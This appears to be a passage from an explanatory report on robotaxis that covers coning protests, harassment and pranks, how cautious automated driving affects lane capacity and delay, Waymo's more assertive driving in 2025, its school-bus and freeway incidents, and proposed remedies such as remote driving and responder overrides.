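The ADS will not drive on with an unexpected object, such as a traffic cone, on the bonnet. A remote assistant may be able to see the cone but cannot remove it, so the car stays there until someone at the scene lifts the cone off.

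The activists complained that robotaxis blocked buses and emergency crews and that their cameras recorded people in the street. They wanted better public transport rather than more cars in the city. Waymo called coning vandalism and said it would report interference with its cars to the police. It is unclear whether the police acted on any such reports. Cruise said that deliberately obstructing its cars risked causing congestion. That was a fair objection, since a coned car can block a bus just as a stalled one can. Regulators approved the expansion that August despite the campaign.

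The number of coned cars is unknown. At the time, California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of immobilized cars only through social media and news reports, according to the California State Assembly. Operators must now report how long each immobilized car stood still, how they tried to move it before a human drove it, and whether several of their cars stopped at once. These reports could reveal a new wave of coning, but the Assembly's list of what they contain does not include whether someone stopped the car on purpose. A car that drives off by itself after a passer-by removes the cone would not count as immobilized.

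Coning therefore shows how little effort it takes to stop a robotaxi, but not how often robotaxis stall without interference.

### Harassment, pranks and vandalism

Researchers had seen a wider range of such behaviour before the campaign. *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (2020) borrowed the term "griefing" from online gaming to describe it. The paper discusses examples from road studies of cars that only appeared driverless, and notes that the public's unexpected reactions to automated vehicles range from curiosity to vandalism.

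Stopping can put a passenger in danger when people block the car to harass them. In September 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo in San Francisco and asked the woman inside for her phone number. The car stayed where it was. The men would have known that a human driver might reverse or edge around them.

In a 2025 prank, about 50 people filled a dead-end street in San Francisco with waiting Waymos by ordering them at the same time, and nobody got in. The prank exploited the booking system rather than the cars' caution. The organizer, Riley Walz, compared it to an attack that overloads a website with requests. Waymo charged the participants a small no-show fee and stopped offering rides nearby until the next morning.

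Vandalism of automated vehicles predates both. The New York Times reported 20 acts of vandalism, including slashed tyres, against Waymo vehicles in Arizona between 2017 and the end of 2018, according to Gizmodo. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown set fire to an empty Waymo. People burned several more in Los Angeles in June 2025, during protests against immigration raids, and Waymo suspended its service downtown. The vehicles' caution plays only a small part in such attacks, because a human driver should not drive through a crowd either.

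People make automated vehicles stop for different reasons. A pedestrian who steps out wants to save a few seconds, and on a crosswalk may be using a legal right of way. A protester wants attention, so a public prosecution might help the cause. A prankster wants a good story, while a harasser wants to keep the passenger from leaving. A protest or a prank can also be a crime.

### Countermeasures and their costs

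Remote staff can speak to a frightened passenger, call the police or suggest another route, but they cannot remove a person or a cone. Their time is also limited. A prank that held up 50 cars, each needing an assistant's full attention, would have occupied most of the roughly 70 assistants Waymo had on duty in early 2026.

Penalties work best against people who expect the company or the police to identify them. Robotaxis carry cameras, but Meyhofer said people bullied Uber's cars despite being on video. Retaliation worked in the experiment by Cooper and colleagues because the same person met the same car 20 times. To retaliate against the right person on a city street, a fleet would have to recognize individual drivers and pedestrians, which would seriously intrude on their privacy. A car that retaliated by driving slowly would also delay its own passengers and everyone behind it.

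Millard-Ball describes how cities could put up roadside fences and fine more jaywalkers, but both measures would restrict all pedestrians because some might exploit robotaxis. Since 2023, however, California police can generally stop a jaywalker only if there is an immediate danger of a collision. Millard-Ball's alternative is to create more pedestrian streets and have cars drop people off at the edge of busy commercial districts.

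The remaining option is to make yielding less predictable, but a company could hardly defend that as a safety policy. In the crosswalk game, waiting becomes the better choice for the pedestrian if the car keeps going in slightly more than one in a million conflicts. If each of Waymo's roughly 51,000 daily rides in California involved two conflicts with pedestrians, its cars would keep going about three times a month and could hit anyone who had decided to cross.

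Soni and Fox (2026) explored a milder version in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*. As their small vehicle and a pedestrian approached the same point, the software repeatedly chose at random between full and half speed. The chance of slowing rose as the two got closer but never reached certainty. They suggest that the vehicle need not threaten a collision, because people also dislike a vehicle coming too close.

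In the trial, 27 people each made 20 crossings, and the pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts. The vehicle moved at only 0.2 metres per second, the pedestrians had to take small steps, and a safety operator on board could cut the power. The operator, whose intervention was the most certain way to stop the vehicle, made three emergency stops. All three pedestrians involved said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would otherwise have been less aggressive.

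The pedestrians' behaviour best fitted a model in which a collision or near miss was only as bad as losing three seconds, which could never outweigh the ten-second wait in the crosswalk game. Even with a 20-second penalty, the car would have to keep coming in more than half of all conflicts to make waiting the better choice. At normal driving speeds, that would put people at real risk, especially small children and blind pedestrians, who may not notice that the car is still moving.

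## What cautious driving costs traffic

A robotaxi that gives way to every pedestrian delays itself and the drivers behind it by a few seconds each time. Leaving long gaps, pulling away slowly and waiting for a wide opening at a junction also cause small delays, and the car does these things all day. It blocks the road much less often, but a blockage can hold up hundreds of people at once. The two kinds of delay need separate calculations, because a company could reduce one without reducing the other.

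### Headway and capacity

Headway is the time between the front of one car passing a point and the front of the next car passing it. It determines a lane's capacity, the largest number of cars the lane can carry in an hour:

capacity = 3,600 ÷ mean headway in seconds

*Can Human Drivers and Connected Autonomous Vehicles Co-exist in Lane-Free Traffic?* (2025) cites a capacity of about 2,000 cars an hour for an ordinary lane, which corresponds to a mean headway of 1.8 seconds. If a fifth of the cars are automated and keep a headway of 2.4 seconds while the rest average 1.8, the mean rises to 1.92 seconds and capacity falls to 1,875 cars an hour, a loss of about 6%. If the automated cars kept 1.2 seconds instead, capacity would rise to 2,143.

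The loss matters only when the road is nearly full. If 1,500 cars arrive an hour, the lane can carry them all with or without the loss. If 1,950 arrive and the lane's capacity is 1,875, a queue grows by 75 cars an hour. Over the first hour, the drivers in the queue lose a total of 37.5 hours.

Robotaxis are still far from a fifth of traffic. They made up an estimated 0.2% of San Francisco's driving in 2022. At that share, a lane would carry about one fewer car an hour with an extra 0.6 seconds of headway, and at ten times that share it would carry 13 fewer. The effect could be larger on streets where robotaxis are concentrated.

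### The safe-distance formula

How much room a car needs depends on what its developers assume about the car ahead. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) made these assumptions explicit. The paper, from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, presents a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which translates the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas.

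For two cars in one lane, the worst case in RSS is that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car speeds up until it responds, then brakes to a stop. The smallest gap that still prevents a collision is:

minimum gap = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*

Here *v* is the rear car's speed, *u* is the front car's speed and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates at up to *a* during that time and then brakes at *b* or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than *B*. The first two terms give the distance the rear car travels before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

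The table applies the formula to two cars travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph). The rear car takes half a second to respond, during which it may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. Each car is 5 metres long, and the capacity is for a lane in which every car keeps exactly the minimum gap. The values are illustrative.

| Hardest braking by the front car (m/s²) | Weakest braking by the rear car (m/s²) | Minimum gap (metres) | Headway (seconds) | Capacity (cars an hour) |
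|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 22 | 1.35 | 2,670 |
| 10 | 6 | 27 | 1.6 | 2,250 |
| 8 | 4 | 40 | 2.27 | 1,590 |
| No limit | 6 | 47 | 2.6 | 1,380 |

If no limit is assumed on how hard the front car can brake, the rear car must treat every car ahead as already stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that this does not allow a normal flow of traffic. Assuming a lower limit shortens the required gap, but the safety guarantee fails if a real car brakes harder than that. They therefore want regulators to set the values, which could differ between dry and icy roads.

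Human drivers often leave less room than the formula requires. Under the assumptions in the first row, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond would need 51 metres, but a headway of 1.8 seconds leaves only 31 metres. This usually causes no crash, because the car ahead rarely brakes as hard as it can without warning. An automated car that responds in half a second can meet the formula with a shorter gap than human drivers usually leave, so a formal safety rule does not necessarily reduce capacity.

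RSS also excludes some forms of caution. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider it overcautious for a car to change lanes only when every other driver could carry on undisturbed, because the car would block traffic.

### Cruise control and stop-and-go waves

Capacity also depends on how drivers respond when someone ahead slows down. If each driver brakes a little harder than the one in front, a small slowdown grows into a stop-and-go wave that travels backwards along the road. Engineers call a line of cars string stable if slowdowns shrink as they pass along it, and string unstable if they grow.

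The best road evidence comes from adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a chosen time gap to the car ahead. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) tested seven car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. In most tests, one car followed a lead car through planned speed changes. The researchers fitted a mathematical model to each car's response and found all seven string unstable at both the shortest and longest gap settings.

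Gunter and colleagues then put seven identical cars behind a leader, using the shortest following setting. The leader slowed from 50 to 44 mph. By the last car, that 6 mph dip had grown to 25 mph, and the cruise control switched off because the car had fallen below the system's minimum operating speed. They did not compare the systems with human drivers, who also amplify slowdowns, and they caution that the systems may still do better.

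A longer following gap can keep a slowdown from growing as it passes down a line of cars. For *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control*, Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues (2021) drove a line of ten cars on a Hungarian test track behind a leader that slowed from 30 or 40 km/h. On the shortest gap setting, the typical slowdown more than doubled between the first following car and the last. It stayed about the same on the medium setting and shrank by almost half on the longest.

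However, the longest setting could leave more than four seconds between cars at 30 km/h. If everyone drove this way, traffic would be smoother, but each lane would carry fewer than 800 cars an hour, a large loss of capacity. Better sensing might avoid this trade-off. In *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity*, Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2022) argue that using radar to track two vehicles ahead, instead of one, can make cruise control string stable in a wide range of situations.

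### One car that calms the others

Engineers can also program an automated car to remove stop-and-go waves that human drivers create. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, put 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres around and told the drivers to close any gap that opened. Waves appeared even though the track had no junctions or lane changes. The researchers then had one car hold roughly the average speed of the traffic, slowing further only when safety required it.

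The traffic waves died down, fuel use fell by up to 40%, and the number of cars passing a point rose by up to 15%. A trained human driver did the smoothing in one of the three experiments, so the benefit came from the style of driving rather than from automation. The single lane also helped, because no other car could cut into the gap ahead.

*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of one specially programmed car in the morning rush hour on November 16, 2022, on Interstate 24 near Nashville, which has four lanes in that direction. Roadside cameras tracked the surrounding traffic. The variance of speed, which measures how much cars speed up and slow down, was 50% lower over the 1.4 km behind the car than in front of it. The effect was strongest within 200 to 400 metres, and traffic waves began to return after about 600 metres.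 The test covered only one car on one morning, and the comparison does not show whether anyone's journey became faster.

### Robotaxis at junctions and in lanes

In *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined robotaxis in ordinary service, whose behavior can't be inferred from cruise control or cars programmed to smooth traffic. They used video from a helicopter that followed driverless robotaxis around Phoenix in January 2023. When a queue moved off at a green light, robotaxis left about 2 seconds behind the human-driven car in front. In an earlier study they cite, human drivers averaged 2.31 seconds when second in the queue and 1.86 seconds when sixth.

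Robotaxis were about as quick as people on this measure, but the video contained only seven cases. The measurements also start with the second car in the queue, so they leave out how long a robotaxi at the front takes to react to the green light.

Much of the other evidence comes from a dataset Waymo published for researchers. Its recordings date from before 2021, and every robotaxi in them took longer to follow the car ahead at a green light than the robotaxis in Phoenix did. Waymo's driving may have become less hesitant since then, but Zhang and colleagues warn that Waymo's smoothing of the data could also explain some of the difference.

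In *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024), Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues used that dataset and a similar one from Lyft's test cars to study junctions with stop signs on every approach. They measured the time between one car leaving the point where two paths cross and the next car reaching it.

| Cars crossing | Waymo dataset (seconds) | Lyft dataset (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| A human driver after another human driver | 4.08 | 4.68 |
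| An automated car after a human driver | 5.33 | 7.35 |
| A human driver after an automated car | 3.83 | 3.85 |

Waymo's cars left 1.25 seconds more time than human drivers, and Lyft's left 2.67 seconds more. If 100 robotaxis an hour each add 1.25 seconds while ten other cars are waiting, the drivers of those cars lose a total of about 21 minutes every hour. Human drivers recovered some of the time by following Lyft's cars more closely than they followed each other. They also seemed to take advantage of Lyft's cars more often than Waymo's, which fits the idea that people drive more pushily around a more hesitant car.

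Long gaps encourage other drivers to cut in. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) found that human drivers on highways in the Waymo dataset accepted a median gap of 7.58 metres when cutting in ahead of a Waymo, compared with 9.57 metres ahead of a human-driven car. They also cut in ahead of Waymos at higher speeds, 51.7 km/h compared with 37.7 km/h. At 51.7 km/h, a car covers 7.58 metres in about half a second.

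A driver who cuts in front of a robotaxi uses space the robotaxi had left empty, so the lane loses no capacity at that moment. But the robotaxi then has to slow down to restore its gap, and the slowdown may grow as it spreads to the cars behind.

### Why the results differ

*Impact of an Autonomous Shuttle Service on Urban Road Capacity* (2024) reviews simulations with conflicting results. In one, automated cars increased a city network's capacity by up to 40%, while in another an automated shuttle service increased delay, particularly outside peak hours. Much of the disagreement comes from researchers' assumptions about the share of automated cars, their connections to each other and their settings.

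The share of cars that are automated can matter a great deal. In the lane-free simulation, cars ignore lane markings and the automated ones communicate with each other. A road that could carry 8,100 human-driven cars an hour could carry 16,700 automated ones. Capacity fell to 13,300 when human drivers made up 5% of the traffic, and to 11,700 at 10%. A result for a fully automated road is therefore a poor guide to traffic in a city with a few thousand robotaxis. Smoothing traffic waves takes fewer automated cars, but it also works better with more of them, according to the simulations in *Traffic smoothing through automated vehicle control with optimal parameter selection* (2025).

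Connected cars can signal each other when they are about to brake, so they can follow closely without amplifying slowdowns. Ciuffo and colleagues note that most simulations in which automation increases capacity depend on such communication. A robotaxi behind an ordinary car has to detect the braking with its own sensors.

The gaps assumed between cars can determine a simulation's result. *MIXSim* (Haris and Roncoli, 2026) models city traffic in which the mix of automated and human-driven cars determines how many cars a lane can carry and how quickly a queue leaves a traffic light. One of its illustrations assumes a time gap of 0.9 seconds for automated cars and 3.0 seconds for human drivers. At 30 km/h, with 5 metres of road for each stationary car, the paper's formula gives a capacity of 2,400 cars an hour for a lane of automated cars and 1,000 for a lane of human drivers, a gain of 140%.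 If the human drivers instead had a headway of 1.9 seconds, close to what researchers have measured at green lights, the gain would be 27%.

Real robotaxis may not keep gaps as short as 0.9 seconds. Zhang and colleagues observe that safety, reliability, regulation and passenger comfort have shaped automated driving more than efficient traffic flow has.

### The cost of a blocked lane

The delay from a blockage depends on how many cars arrive, how many can still get past, and how long the blockage lasts. Suppose a street can carry 1,600 vehicles an hour in one direction and 1,200 an hour arrive. A robotaxi stalls and cuts capacity to 700 an hour for 15 minutes.

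1. During the stall, 500 more vehicles an hour arrive than can pass, so the queue reaches 125 after a quarter of an hour.
2. Once the robotaxi has gone, 1,600 vehicles an hour can leave while 1,200 still arrive. The queue shrinks by 400 an hour and takes almost 19 minutes to clear.
3. The queue lasts about 34 minutes and averages half its peak length, or 62.5 vehicles. Multiplying the two gives a total delay of about 35 vehicle-hours.

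About 675 vehicles pass through the queue and lose an average of three minutes each. More than half arrive after the robotaxi has left, so their drivers may never learn what caused the delay.

With times in hours and flows in vehicles an hour, the general formula is:

delay = ½ × (length of stall)² × (demand − reduced capacity) × (full capacity − reduced capacity) ÷ (full capacity − demand)

It applies when demand lies between the reduced and the full capacity. The next table gives the delay in vehicle-hours for the same street.

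| Vehicles arriving per hour | 5-minute stall | 15-minute stall | 30-minute stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 14 | 56 |
| 1,200 | 3.9 | 35 | 141 |
| 1,400 | 11 | 98 | 394 |

A stall that lasts twice as long causes four times the delay, so a company can cut delay substantially by clearing stalled cars faster, even if it cannot prevent the stalls. Timing matters just as much, because the same stall causes no queue in light traffic.

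The formula assumes that drivers do not turn off and that the queue does not reach another junction. Drivers who take another route reduce the delay on this street but may add to it elsewhere. A queue of 125 cars in two lanes is more than 400 metres long, enough to block several cross streets in a dense city centre. The actual delay could then be much higher than the formula gives.

### Buses and trams

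Counting vehicles understates the delay on streets with public transport. Suppose that six of the 675 vehicles in the example are buses with 50 passengers each, and the rest are cars with 1.5 people each. If each vehicle loses about three minutes, the bus passengers lose about 16 hours and the people in the cars lose about 53. The buses, which are fewer than 1% of the vehicles, therefore account for almost a quarter of the lost time.

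Trams are more vulnerable because they cannot steer around a stopped car. Suppose a robotaxi blocks the track for 15 minutes and a tram with 60 passengers arrives every five minutes, starting when the robotaxi stops. Three trams wait for 15, 10 and 5 minutes, and their passengers lose a total of 30 hours, even if every car on the street gets past. A 30-minute stall would delay six trams, and their passengers would lose 105 hours.

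These sums leave out the people waiting at later stops. After the track clears, the delayed trams travel close together, and the first is likely to be crowded and to fall further behind as more passengers board. Most of the stalls San Francisco recorded in 2022 were on streets with bus or tram routes, so stalls may often delay public transport.

### Double-parking and crashes

Human drivers block lanes too. If a delivery driver double-parks on the example street for five minutes and reduces its capacity as much as a stalled robotaxi does, the stop causes 3.9 vehicle-hours of delay. Nine such stops cause as much delay as one 15-minute robotaxi stall. On a street where drivers double-park all day, an occasional stalled robotaxi may add little to the total delay. But a delivery van usually has a driver nearby who can move it when a tram arrives.

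Crashes usually take longer to clear. If one reduces the street's capacity to 700 for 45 minutes, the delay is about 316 vehicle-hours, as much as nine 15-minute stalls. A fleet that prevents one such crash could therefore cause eight stalls and still reduce total delay, without counting any injuries it prevents. Whether a fleet reduces delay depends on how many stalls it causes for each crash it prevents, and on whether both happen on equally busy streets.

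### Empty miles

Robotaxis also add to traffic when they drive without passengers. *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, by Abdelhalim, analysed the 86 million miles that Waymo reported to California regulators for its passenger service from August 2023 to December 2025. The cars carried passengers for only about 54% of that distance and spent the rest driving to pickups or moving around between requests.

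The share with a passenger rose from 36% in the first month to between 55% and 57% by mid-2025, then levelled off. Empty driving per trip fell from 5.1 miles to 2.8 miles over the whole period.

Driving without passengers is part of running a taxi service and has little to do with caution, since a less cautious robotaxi would still have to drive to its next customer. Ordinary ride-hailing has a similar problem, with drivers covering an estimated 40% or more of their miles without a paying passenger. But empty cars take up as much of a lane as full ones, so they make queues more likely on busy roads and add to the delay when any vehicle blocks a lane.

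## Making robotaxis less hesitant, and what can go wrong

A company can make its cars wait less by letting them move on weaker evidence that the way is clear, or by improving the software so that the evidence is stronger. Accepting weaker evidence reduces needless waiting but makes a car more likely to move when the way isn't clear. Raising a braking threshold involves a similar tradeoff. Better software can reduce both kinds of error, but people outside the company will find it hard to tell which method it used.

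### The trade-off curve

Suppose a robotaxi is waiting to turn across oncoming traffic. Its automated driving system scores each gap for danger, and the car goes if the score is below a threshold. The car can err by refusing a safe gap, which is hesitation, or by taking an unsafe one.

In the next table, the scores of safe and unsafe gaps are each assumed to follow a bell curve. The centres of the two curves are three standard deviations apart for the current software and four for an improved version. The error rates are far higher than any real car could have, to keep the comparison easy to follow.

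| Software | Threshold | Safe gaps refused | Unsafe gaps taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Cautious | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Current | Medium | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Current | Bold | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Improved | Cautious | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| Improved | Medium | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Improved | Bold | 0.6% | 6.7% |

Changing the threshold at which the current software accepts a gap in traffic trades one error for another. A bolder setting makes the car refuse fewer safe gaps but accept more unsafe ones, and a more cautious setting does the opposite. Improving perception or planning can reduce both errors.

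A company that switches from the current medium setting to the improved bold one can cut hesitation by 90% without its cars taking more unsafe gaps. If it switches from the current cautious setting instead, its cars will take almost three times as many unsafe gaps. In either case, a driver waiting behind one of the cars would notice only that it hesitates much less.

Hesitation can also be dangerous, for example when other drivers swerve around a waiting car. If the graph showed crashes instead of unsafe gaps, the curve might therefore turn upward again at the very cautious end. A car that cautious would become both quicker and safer if its developers made it bolder. Waymo has said something like this happened to its cars.

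### Waymo's more assertive driving in 2025

Waymo's cars used to give way to almost everyone. The reporter Katherine Bindley recalled in NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that if a Waymo reached a four-way stop at the same time as another car, it would always let the other car go first.

Reports that Waymo's cars had become less hesitant appeared in June 2025, after a San Francisco Chronicle reporter rode in one with William Riggs, an engineering professor who studies them. The car began rolling at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had almost finished crossing, according to SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025). David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, said engineers had been testing such behaviour so that passengers would arrive sooner.

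Margines had expected a trade-off between obeying every traffic law and finishing trips in reasonable time, but "it wasn't that at all," he said, as quoted in Highways News' *Driverless taxis “beginning to react like humans” in San Francisco*. He argued that an assertive driver is more predictable to others. He also said Waymo's data showed the change had made its cars safer, but SFist had not seen the data.

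That December, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reported a fuller explanation from Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo. The company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", which Ludwick called necessary for expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco. He said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. He gave the example of a delivery truck stopped on a road with a double yellow line, where a human driver stuck behind it would cross the line to get past. Waymo's cars now do so too.

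The delivery-truck change is closer to better planning than to a lower threshold, because it lets the car do something it couldn't do before. It still carries a risk because the car has to enter the oncoming lane. One frequent passenger told Bindley that she used to avoid taking Waymos downtown, after once sitting for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She now finds they manoeuvre at least as well as an Uber driver.

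Other changes were less welcome. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, and another changed lanes without signalling. Ludwick would not discuss particular incidents but said the company designs its cars to follow the rules of the road.

These accounts show that Waymo deliberately made its cars more assertive, but not how the change affected safety. The company told Bindley that it had 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but that figure does not compare its cars before and after the change. Some of the pushy driving also happened months before the Chronicle's ride. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes how a Washington Post journalist recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past as he tried to use a crosswalk.

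### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and stay stopped while children get on or off. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side, passing close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened a federal investigation that October. Its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), described earlier incidents of this kind as highly likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

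Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes in Austin by early December. In one, a Waymo drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to a school district letter quoted by GovTech.

Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles that month. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that Waymo said a software issue had contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then proceeding. Those cars did not wait long enough. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the defect to software that Waymo began releasing on August 20, 2025 and began replacing on November 5.

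The violations continued after the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on January 12, 2026, that happened after the car had stopped correctly. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Four human drivers went past. Meanwhile, the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms. Another human driver followed it. Nobody was hurt, and the NTSB had not determined a cause when it published this preliminary report in March.

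Another Waymo passed an Austin school bus on March 25, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). NHTSA's recall query of November 9, 2026 concerns whether the December remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it covers happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

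Austin's school district records thousands of stop-arm violations a year, and human drivers commit the vast majority of them, according to School Bus Fleet. But humans also drive nearly all the cars in Austin. A fair comparison with robotaxis would need the number of stopped buses that each group encountered, which these counts do not include.

### Construction zones and the freeway restriction

Waymo's freeway problems in 2026 also involved cars that kept going when they reached closed construction zones. After several drove into these zones in May, the company paused its freeway service. In June it recalled 3,871 automated driving systems because the software could let a car enter such a zone, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Its recall filing described more than a dozen cases. Freeway rides began to return in late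 July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

On November 5, three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back the traffic behind them on Interstate 280, a maneuver called a traffic break. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that video showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

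California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. A DMV spokesman said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, despite restrictions and corrective actions after the May incidents (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026)). Before the cars can return, Waymo must provide evidence that they can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations.

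Waymo responded that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets while it evaluated its performance, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The pause covers all five areas where Waymo had offered freeway rides: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on ordinary streets continue, and the company planned to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The DMV has given no date for lifting the restriction, and the national pause appeared to still be in place in early December 2026.

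Regulators have not attributed the school-bus or freeway failures to Waymo's push for assertive driving. The school-bus defect dates from a release two months after the first accounts of bolder driving, but that is weak evidence of a connection. In the January case, the car waited until a human gave it a wrong answer. On the freeways, the ADS may have failed to recognize that the road was closed. If so, a more cautious threshold might have made little difference. Settling the question would require Waymo's records of what each release changed.

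Fixing these failures could bring some hesitation back. A car that won't pass a school bus until it is certain the bus is inactive may get stuck behind an empty one parked with a faulty light. If the car treats every row of freeway cones as a closure, it will sometimes brake for cones that only mark the shoulder.

### Choosing a stopping place by its effect on others

Some remedies aim to make stops shorter or less disruptive without making the car drive less cautiously. One is for the ADS, when choosing where to stop, to consider how long it would delay other people. The planner could first rule out places such as tram tracks and fire-station exits, then weigh the risk of injury against delay at the remaining places.

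Tandon and colleagues recommend better stopping places, but their evidence comes from incidents rather than trials. It shows that cars need a planner to choose these places, but not that such a planner works. They also describe the Curb Data Specification, a standard digital format for kerb rules and loading zones, which could help a car find a legal space. But the available kerb data is incomplete, is updated only about once a quarter and omits temporary obstructions.

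The main new risk is that the car travels further while something is wrong with it, or moves when it should stay stopped, as a Cruise robotaxi did after a collision in 2023.

### Recognizing closures, gestures and uniforms

A car can avoid some stalls and incursions if it learns about a closure before it arrives. The US Department of Transportation's Work Zone Data Exchange lets road agencies publish lane closures and detours in a form that software can read. Coverage is limited to the agencies that take part. Developers could mistakenly treat a missing entry as proof that the road is open, when the crew may have started early.

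When a person directs traffic, the ADS has to interpret their gestures. Tandon and colleagues cite a neural network that recognized traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds each time. A car at 25 mph travels about 7 metres in that time. At a 3% error rate, if an officer signalled to 200 robotaxis during a power cut, about six would misread the signal.

The researchers tested the network under controlled conditions with a limited set of standard gestures. It is unclear how well it would work in smoke or bad weather, or when a vehicle partly hides the officer. More general models that combine images and language still interpret pedestrians' moving gestures poorly. Some robotaxis already respond to police gestures, according to a review by the testing company TÜV SÜD, but that does not show how reliably they do so at a chaotic scene.

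An ADS that misreads a "stop" gesture as "go" could drive into a crew, and the opposite mistake leaves the car blocking the road. Obeying gestures also gives pranksters another way to control the car, since anyone can buy a reflective vest. Tandon and colleagues therefore want the ADS to estimate separately what a gesture means and whether the person has the authority to make it. If it required strong evidence of authority, it would obey fewer impostors but also ignore more plain-clothes officers.

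Spoken instructions raise similar problems. Researchers have trained models to turn commands such as "pull over at the curb" into a planned path, but mainly in simulated or restricted settings. Most of these systems assume that the instruction is valid and clear.

### Remote driving within the limits of a safe stop

Remote driving could end some stalls that remote advice cannot. Companies already drive vehicles remotely on real roads, where operators use a steering wheel, pedals and a 360-degree camera view. The difficulty is that the connection can fail. Backup networks help, but the operator cannot control phone masts or how many other people are using them.

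An ADS that needs a remote driver may also be unable to stop safely without one. Brettin and colleagues therefore propose adding a separate system that performs only the minimal risk manoeuvre, and limiting remote operation to places where that system works. Their design departs from ISO 23793-1, which makes the manoeuvre a function of the ADS. They illustrate the design with a worked example, so its performance on the road remains to be shown.

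Other researchers propose keeping a free corridor ahead of the car, long enough for it to stop without steering. If the car takes half a second to detect a lost connection and then brakes at a moderate 3 metres per second squared, the corridor must be about 6 metres long at 10 mph and 26 metres at 25 mph. A low speed limit, like the 10 mph that Tesla sets for its remote staff, makes the method much more practical on a crowded street. The corridor protects whatever is in front of the car, but not a driver following too closely behind. Brettin and colleagues note that, according to BSI's guidance on remote operation, a straight-line stop is unlikely to be low-risk in many situations.

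Remote staff can also make mistakes when the connection is working, as the assistant in Michigan did. With remote driving, a similar mistake would directly affect how the car moves, unless the car can check or refuse the command.

### Letting responders move the car

If nobody can move the car remotely, a police officer or firefighter at the scene may have to. Austin police have done this after the March 2026 shooting and when cars stopped in severe weather. These cases show that manual override can work, but they were not controlled tests and provide little evidence of how long a crew would take the first time. Tandon and colleagues object that such procedures take up the time of people with more urgent things to do.

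An override also needs protection against misuse, since a thief could use it to drive the car away. If the override requires a call to the company, a busy hotline can leave the officer waiting, as happened to a San Francisco dispatcher during the 2025 blackout. A code or key issued to emergency services would avoid the call, but someone could copy or steal it.

The car must also stay under the responder's control until the responder releases it. In 2022, San Francisco police pulled over a driverless car that had its headlights off. After the officer walked away, the car moved forward, then stopped again with its hazard lights flashing. Even that short movement could have injured a firefighter laying a hose in front of the car.

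## Laws on clearing stalled vehicles and obeying first responders

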